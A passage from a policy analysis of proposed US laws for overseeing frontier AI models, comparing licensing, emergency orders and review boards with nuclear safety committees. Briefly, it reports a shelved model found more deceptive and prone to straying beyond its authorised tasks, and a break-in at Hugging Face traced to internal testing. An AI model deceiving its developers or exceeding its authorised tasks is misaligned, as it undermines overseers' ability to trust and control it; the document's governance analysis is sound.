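These duties would take a while to begin, though the power to issue emergency orders would have no such delay. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days, no developer would have to retain an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law.

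### Approving rules and forbidding releases

The Board of Frontier Models could have vetoed the state's regulations, which neither nuclear committee could do, but it would have had no authority over a particular model. If a developer had announced a dangerous release for the following week, the Board could at most have approved or rejected a rule that applied in later years. SB 813's commission and the AI Safety Board in Warner's September bill would also have worked through standards.

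Good standards still matter, because someone has to decide what counts as too dangerous before anyone can enforce a limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders in September that "the government, not AI companies" should make that decision. They called binding government standards the minimum they would expect from a federal law.

S.5616 went further and would have let the Under Secretary forbid a release. After a developer gave notice and submitted its test results, the Under Secretary could have opened a review of up to 90 days, and would have had to explain any ban. A second review and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary could each have taken another 90 days. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to 10 years in prison.

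The U.S. Senate bill gave the Under Secretary a veto rather than a true licensing power. A reactor company may not build until the NRC grants a permit, but the bill only banned the release of models that the Under Secretary had already prohibited. It did not expressly make a developer wait for the review to finish, so a company could perhaps have sent its notice one day and released the model the next. A ban on day 90 would then have been nearly useless, because people would already have downloaded the model's weights. The Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation, which might have fixed the problem.

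The bill would have authorised $50 million for the Office, five times CAISI's yearly budget. It would also have let the Office hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules on appointment and pay.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model. The order could cover the model's development, a company's internal use of it, or its release. A narrow order might, for example, bar a company from letting a model run unsupervised on the company's research computers without restricting the public version.

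An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would not have to reply, even though the IVO's routine advice would get a written answer in two weeks. The regular reports to Congress on emergency powers would list the orders that the Secretary had issued, renewed or rescinded, but would not have to include warnings that led to no action. State attorneys general who had opted in would receive the referrals, so some people outside the department would know about them. DNFSB's procedure for urgent warnings is better because the president must explain the decision to Congress.

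#### How an order would work

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger left no time for this.

After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever came first. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding.

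A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, 10 times the maximum for refusing an IVO access. A person who disobeyed willfully could get up to 10 years in prison. An order would normally extend to modified copies of the model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by making small changes to the model and renaming it.

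#### What counts as imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so almost any model that is dangerous today could be said to pose a present catastrophic risk. The power may therefore be broader than "imminent" suggests, and a court would probably have to decide how broad.

The definition also leaves out a model's benefits, which an IVO weighs in its assessment. An IVO could conclude that a model's usefulness outweighed its danger, and the Secretary could still suspend the model because the danger was present. That seems right for an emergency power. But it means a favourable assessment would not fully protect a developer, and the bill doesn't explain how the Secretary should treat such an assessment.

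*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that under the bill the government "can see a lot, but still only act on large events". Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, such as the theft of a model's weights, involve no harm, but an order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. If an answer on day 21 were inadequate but the risk fell short of that threshold, the Under Secretary would have few options beyond asking for more assessments.

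Another clause might give a Secretary who wanted more discretion a reason not to publish methods for judging such risks. The Secretary would have to complete a technical assessment using the Commerce Department's published methods before making a final finding, but would not need an assessment if the department had published none. The bill should require the department to publish methods.

### Who should be able to stop a model

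By September 2026, many in Congress supported letting the government block a model, but they agreed much less on who should decide. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report on a draft bill that Ted Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, let companies challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

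The draft also included a "duty of care", an obligation to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Companies would then have to explain their precautions before anything went wrong.

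The talks came at a time of unusual alarm about AI. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, partly because colleagues believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Even so, the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board.

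Part of the disagreement was about testing. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wrote that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, a narrower subject than Warner's bills cover. Cruz prefers that "independent judges", rather than a new board, decide whether a model is too dangerous.

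#### A board

A board of experts would probably make the best-informed decision. Several members would have to agree, so one person's politics or friendships would matter less. Members who disagreed could publish a dissent.

A board needs a quorum to act by ordinary vote. DNFSB has lacked one since January 2025, so if Congress had given it the power to close buildings, it could not have used that power by an ordinary vote for nearly two years. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could also very probably dismiss the members of an AI board with the power to stop releases. Congress could let the chair alone issue a short-term order when a vote was impossible, though this would lose some of the advantage of having a board.

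#### The Commerce Secretary

A single official can act overnight, and speed matters if a model is already loose on the internet. The public also knows whom to blame. But the Commerce Secretary promotes American business, serves a president who may have strong views about particular AI companies, and usually has no expertise in machine learning.

The FRONTIER Act tries to control this with procedure. But the only person the Secretary must consult is the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints and whose advice the Secretary may reject. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a company could lose its product for 45 days and never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was justified.

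One valuable limit in the FRONTIER Act is that its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic's models without published rules and without giving customers reasons. To issue an order based on such a risk under the act, the department would have to tell the company what the danger was and what would end the restriction. It could avoid these requirements by relying on a different danger and a different law.

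#### Judges

Judges have the strongest protection of the three, because a president cannot dismiss a federal judge. They also have to hear both sides and give reasons. But they can't test a model themselves, so they would depend on experts chosen by the government and the company. A judge might be reluctant to halt a product worth billions of dollars based on a classified test that few people understand.

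Review by "independent judges" can favour the company or the government, depending on when it happens. If the government needs a court's permission before it can act, the model stays available while lawyers prepare the case. If the company has to sue afterwards, the model stays off the market, and the FRONTIER Act would have the judge defer to the Secretary unless a final order was arbitrary or unlawful.

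A sensible compromise would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model at once for about two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer. American courts already use a similar limit for temporary restraining orders, which normally expire after 14 days if the judge grants them without hearing the other side. A standing board could give the judge a technical opinion that neither the company nor the Secretary had paid for. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order if the board had an empty seat.

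There was no sign of such a compromise by early December. Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In November, members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

### The model OpenAI shelved

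In September 2026 OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, without being ordered to. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On 28 September Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

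Outside authority could have added something even though OpenAI made the cautious choice, because the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Another developer with the same results might have released the model, and OpenAI might decide differently next time. Advice, a duty to respond and the power to stop a model would each have changed a different part of this process.

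An outside advisory committee could have checked whether OpenAI's tests measured the right things. It would probably have agreed with the decision, so its immediate effect would have been small. A public letter would have been more useful to other developers, who may be training models with the same fault.

A duty to respond would have mattered most in November, when OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could have listed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 and what a successor would have to do better. OpenAI would have had 14 days to answer, and the IVO would have given a signed opinion on the answer. A second opinion is most useful at this point because a company that has just lost a release has a strong incentive to believe that its next model is fixed.

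OpenAI's caution caused a delay that its rivals did not share. If a public body had set the limit for deception, a competitor with similar results would have had to stop too. A common limit would have removed OpenAI's disadvantage, provided that the body could write a test that developers couldn't easily train their models to pass.

Requiring a license before release would have made no difference to GPT-6.1, because OpenAI would not have applied for one. It might have delayed GPT-6.2 considerably. If OpenAI had given notice of the model on 28 September, a review of the length allowed in S.5616 could have lasted until 27 December, well after the actual release. Whether that is too long depends on how likely the reviewers were to find something OpenAI had missed, and nobody has published enough about either model to estimate that likelihood.

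**An order to stop.** The Commerce Secretary would have had no release to block, because OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. An order could still have been useful, since OpenAI could have kept using the model for research. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from internal testing, and a model that strays beyond its authorised tasks is an obvious candidate for another escape. The Secretary could have limited GPT-6.1 to isolated computers, but only after finding that its behaviour posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Deception in a test would probably not be enough by itself to support that finding, though deception by a model with access to OpenAI's own research systems might be.

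## Does the nuclear case carry over to AI?

The argument for an AI board modeled on the nuclear committees has five premises:

1. Outside reviewers made nuclear plants safer.
2. Enough people outside the developers are qualified to review frontier models.
3. Reviewers have an agreed standard to judge a model against.
4. A model has a fixed design, and at some point someone decides whether to use it.
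5. Reviewers can finish before the model is out of date.

If the first premise is false, there is little reason to copy the committees. The other four premises concern whether a copy would work, so if one of them is false, a differently designed board might still be worthwhile.

Few scholars have argued the comparison in full. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the case for it in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They want a permanent body to write and revise standards for AI audits, and they cite nuclear energy, aviation, accounting and medicines as fields where an independent body already does this. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on the liability rules of nuclear energy and three other industries to propose safety documentation for frontier AI.

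Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more hostile, calling the parallels between nuclear proliferation and AI largely unfounded, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. But their main complaint is that AI developers invoke the nuclear comparison while discarding the risk limits and engineering methods that came with nuclear power, which is an argument for copying the nuclear case more closely.

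### Did outside review make nuclear plants safer?

The best evidence comes from the 1960s, when American utilities began ordering much larger reactors. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so a plant that loses its cooling water needs a backup supply to prevent a meltdown. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, nobody had tested how a large reactor would behave in such an accident or proved that the backup systems would work.

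ACRS feared that melted fuel could break through the containment, and it pressed for better emergency cooling. In August 1966 General Electric proposed a second system for flooding the core at Dresden-3 in Illinois, and a way to lower the reactor's pressure automatically so that the emergency pumps could get water in. Westinghouse added its own emergency water tanks later that year. Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023) also credits the committee with prompting a study of emergency plans that eventually led to federal rules on them.

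The committee kept pressing the AEC after a task force of the agency's own experts reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable. The task force also said that a meltdown could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. In February 1968 the committee replied by calling for a "vigorous program" of research on large meltdowns. Partly because of the report and the reply, the AEC commissioned the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of severe accidents.

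Some of the committee's warnings look better with hindsight. In 1964 it reviewed a plant proposed for the coast near Malibu, California, and asked the company to make the emergency power supply high and watertight enough to survive a tsunami. The plant was never built. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

ACRS changed designs and spotted real dangers in these cases, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented. Manufacturers or AEC staff might have made the same changes a few years later, and there is no comparison group because every American commercial power reactor has had to go through the committee since 1957.

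The evidence on DNFSB is even thinner. Congress created the Board just as the Cold War was ending, and the Energy Department soon cut back weapons production, so a safer record afterwards could be due to the cutback rather than the Board. GAO audited the Board's management but did not estimate how many accidents the Board had prevented. The Board lost its quorum in 2025, but severe accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove very little about the Board's effect on safety.

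#### Three Mile Island

The strongest evidence against the first premise is the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Small equipment failures grew into a partial meltdown because the operators, who lacked the information and training to understand what was happening, turned down the emergency cooling. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, notes that the Reactor Safety Study had ranked this type of accident among the most probable. The NRC had distanced itself from the study shortly before the accident.

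ACRS had also received a more specific warning. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed how a reactor's pressure could fall while the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure, kept rising. Operators who watched only the level could conclude that the reactor had plenty of water when it was losing water. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the analysis had reached the manufacturer, the NRC and ACRS, but that nobody had passed the warning to the utilities.

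This is a serious failure for a committee meant to notice what others miss. The President's Commission partly explained it. ACRS was the only body independent of the NRC staff that regularly reviewed safety questions, but its members were part-time, usually met once a month, had no firm procedures and relied on the NRC staff to follow up their concerns. An AI board that received hundreds of incident reports and had nobody to follow them up could fail in the same way.

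The President's Commission still recommended keeping ACRS "in a strengthened role". According to GAO's review of the investigations, *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, the NRC took or planned steps to improve the committee's role. Investigators who had just documented the committee's weaknesses, and had no reason to protect it, thought it worth having. Their view, though only a judgement, is better evidence than praise from the nuclear industry's own magazine.

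#### Cost and delay

For *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023), Emche, Greenwald and colleagues interviewed more than 35 people who had served on the committee, worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or dealt with either. Most wanted shorter and narrower reviews. Some complained that members asked questions out of personal curiosity while applicants paid for the NRC staff's time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants more new reactors, published the report and used it to ask Congress to stop requiring a committee review of every application.

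Much of this criticism concerns repeat reviews of familiar designs. Several interviewees thought the committee was at its best on new questions, such as how large an emergency planning zone a small advanced reactor needs. Frontier models raise new questions far more often than familiar water-cooled reactors do, so the criticism is weaker for AI.

Some interviewees also blamed the committee for slowing the move from analogue to digital controls because its members did not know the current state of the technology. This complaint is more worrying for AI, since an AI board could easily repeat the mistake. A member who last trained a model three years ago might insist on a test that newer methods have made useless.

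### Are there enough qualified reviewers?

The twelve members of ACRS each work no more than 130 days a year. Together they provide at most 1,560 days of work, about as much as seven full-time employees. The committee can stay that small because the NRC staff do the detailed analysis first. A committee of a dozen AI experts would be easy to fill, but it would need someone else to test the AI systems.

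In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, including those for nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft and medical software. Governments did more of the auditing themselves when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risk was uncertain, checking was expensive or the information was sensitive. Frontier AI may have all four features, so they concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit it. They call this estimate rough, and they did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked.

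A simple calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Stein and colleagues assume that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If five developers each released a model every three months, and reviewers spent 45 days checking each one for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, two or three reviews would usually be under way at once, requiring about 90 testers. At an assumed $250,000 a person, they would cost $22.5 million a year, more than twice CAISSI's whole budget.

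Money would not solve the whole problem, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that train them. Outside auditing is also an unsettled profession, and an official hiring an AI auditor today would struggle to say what experience to require. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, identified more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66 percent of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and more than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

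The nuclear field had a similar shortage of independent experts at the start. The people who understood reactors in 1947, including Edward Teller, the first committee's chair, had mostly learned about them in the government's own weapons programme. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a similar path in AI, where Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Research Institute to set standards for audits. Former employees of AI companies are likely to be a board's best source of members, provided they sell their shares and don't expect to return.

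Dividing the work would also reduce the shortage. Stein and colleagues would have government testers handle the most dangerous and secret work, such as attacking a model using access to its internal workings. Private firms under public supervision would check management and most security practices, areas where auditors from other industries already have useful skills. The FRONTIER Act would also give private IVOs much of the work that Stein and colleagues assign to government testers. The government would then need to hire fewer people, but the IVOs would have to recruit from the same small group.

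### Is there an agreed standard?

The NRC can license a reactor only if it has reasonable assurance that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The phrase contains no number, and Emche and colleagues thought committee members needed training in what it requires.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, later suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards, as Khlaaf and Myers West recount. ACRS argued for numerical safety goals in May 1979, seven weeks after Three Mile Island, and produced a trial set in 1980. The NRC adopted goals in 1986, including one that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's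 risk of accidental death.

The committee and its predecessor reviewed reactors for more than 30 years before they had a numerical safety goal. This is the strongest argument that an AI board can start work without a settled standard. Experts can say that a backup pump is too weak, or that a model's safeguards fail too often, before they agree on a precise limit.

The FRONTIER Act's test, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, seems worse than either nuclear standard. Developers would also choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk.

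A worked example shows how far apart two honest reviewers could end up. Imagine a model that speeds up drug research but could also help someone make a dangerous virus. Both reviewers have the same test results and expect an attack to kill 100,000 people. They disagree only about how likely it is that someone will use the model to carry one out. The numbers are invented:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
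| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 10 |
| Lives saved a year by faster drug research | 50 | 50 |
| Result if benefits must outweigh risk | Fails | Passes |
| Result under a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 | Fails | Fails |

Experience would not settle the disagreement soon, because ten years without an attack would be 99 percent likely if A is right and 99.9 percent likely if B is right.

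The benefits can be disputed too. If an older, safer model could already save 45 of those 50 lives, the new model would save only five more, and it would fail even on B's estimate of the risk. The U.S. House bill does not specify whether an IVO should count 50 or five.

A and B could still disagree under a fixed risk limit. If the limit were 1 in 5,000, A would still fail the model and B would pass it. But they could argue only about the risk, and a developer could not make up for weak safeguards by promising a more useful product.

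Critics can reply that a limit is meaningless if nobody can estimate the probability. Reactor engineers faced a similar problem and broke the accident into stages. The Reactor Safety Study separately considered the chance of core damage, the chance that radiation would escape containment, and the resulting illness and death. An AI reviewer could ask whether the model gives useful help with a weapon, how often people get past its safeguards, and whether an attacker would succeed. Testers can measure the first two fairly well. The third is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a reactor valve because it depends on what attackers decide to do.

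A limit could apply to the stages that testers can measure. For instance, it might require the safeguards to stop all but 1 in 10,000 attempts to get instructions for a dangerous virus. Setting that figure would still mean deciding how much danger to accept. Starr thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West criticise AI companies for deciding what is acceptable themselves. A board of experts that chose the limit alone would be open to the same criticism, though it would have less of a financial motive. Congress or a regulator could set the limit instead, with the board advising.

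### Is there a fixed design and a moment to decide?

A reactor application describes a particular plant at a particular site. The owner cannot start the plant without a licence, and some later changes need further approval. The reviewers therefore know what they are judging and when their opinion can affect the decision.

Even in nuclear licensing, the safety review can come too late, as the Fermi case showed. More than 20 years later, the President's Commission found that the full review still came only after companies had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. A check just before a model's release has the same weakness, because the developer has already paid for the training and its customers may be waiting.

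Models also change more often than reactors do. Manheim and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose underlying model OpenAI changed in less than a year before adding the ability to interpret and generate images within the same period. An audit standard written for the first version would not have covered most of what the product could do by the end of 2023.

A model can also become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which used copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier audits had not tested for this because people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do it. A reactor's surroundings can change too, such as when a town grows nearby, but software tools spread in days.

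The FRONTIER Act covers some of these changes by requiring a developer to reassess a model after a "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how the developer deploys it, such as letting customers train it further, publishing its weights or adding a new feature. Because the definition concerns deployment, a company that retrained a model to be better at hacking, and offered it to the same customers in the same way, might argue that it had made no substantial modification. The Under Secretary's rules could prevent this by including any large gain in a dangerous ability in the definition.

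Manheim and colleagues think audits should cover how a company collects data, trains a model, tests it during training and monitors it afterwards, as well as the model itself. This fits the nuclear experience. Guerra and Khlaaf explain that after Three Mile Island, regulators could no longer estimate a plant's risk from its design alone, and had to consider operators' training and whether staff felt responsible for safety.

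A company can have excellent procedures and still produce a dangerous model, so reviewers need to examine both the procedures and the model. The most sensible time to do this is probably before a company first lets its own staff or other AI agents use a new model for real work. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for more examination before both internal and external use. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, but would leave that decision to the developer.

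Publishing a model's weights is the AI decision most like starting a reactor, because everyone can see beforehand what will happen and when. It is harder to reverse, however, since the NRC can order a faulty reactor to shut down but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If legislators wanted to require an outside opinion at only one point, before publication would be a strong choice, although it would miss accidents inside companies.

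### Can review keep pace?

Nuclear development often takes ten to 20 years, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, so a committee that takes a few months adds relatively little. AI developers often release a new version within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The table applies two of the review periods proposed in 2026 to the later versions:

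| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 12 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Days since the previous version | 97 | 29 |
| Latest start of a 21-day review | 22 October | 20 November |
| Latest start of a 45-day review | 28 September | 27 October |

Under the 21-day period in Warner's S.5061, the review of GPT-5.1 would have ended eight days before the review of GPT-5.2 began. Under the 45-day period in the bill for an AI Safety Board, the two reviews would have overlapped by 16 days. Two teams could manage that, though the second would have started without the first team's conclusions.

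The FRONTIER Act's six-month cycle for regular IVO reports is much too slow to check models before release. An IVO that began work when GPT-5 came out would have reported in early February 2026, after two newer versions had replaced the model. The pace of releases was no slower in autumn 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 in September and released GPT-6.2 in November. Regular reports could still show whether a company's safety practices were improving.

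Release dates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because successive versions often have a lot in common. ACRS already decides which documents deserve a full review, and Emche and colleagues propose that it skip methods it has already approved. AI reviewers could similarly run a standard set of tests on every version and reserve the full 45-day review for a model that did much better than the last one at something dangerous.

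This would work only if the tests stayed ahead of the models. Manheim and colleagues doubt that standards written today will be sufficient in a year, and they warn that a model may score well because test material has leaked into its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar point about standards that take years to update, and proposes an institution to set baseline requirements for auditors, inspect their work and revoke the credentials of bad ones. The institution could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. That would be expensive, but repeating one audit in ten, chosen at random, might be enough to discourage careless work.

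Reviewers can also keep pace by lowering their standards. Guerra and Khlaaf, who are strong critics of the AI industry, think this is happening in nuclear licensing because of AI. Technology companies want far more electricity for their data centres, and the two argue that the US government has responded by pressing the NRC to work faster, including with an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors of any type, whether or not the design has a safety record. The Clinch River permit counts against their argument, since the NRC issued it in 14 months with a full committee review, but it was a construction permit for a water-cooled reactor, a kind the NRC knows well. The first sodium-cooled or molten-salt design to go through on the same schedule will be a better test of whether a deadline changes what reviewers are willing to question.
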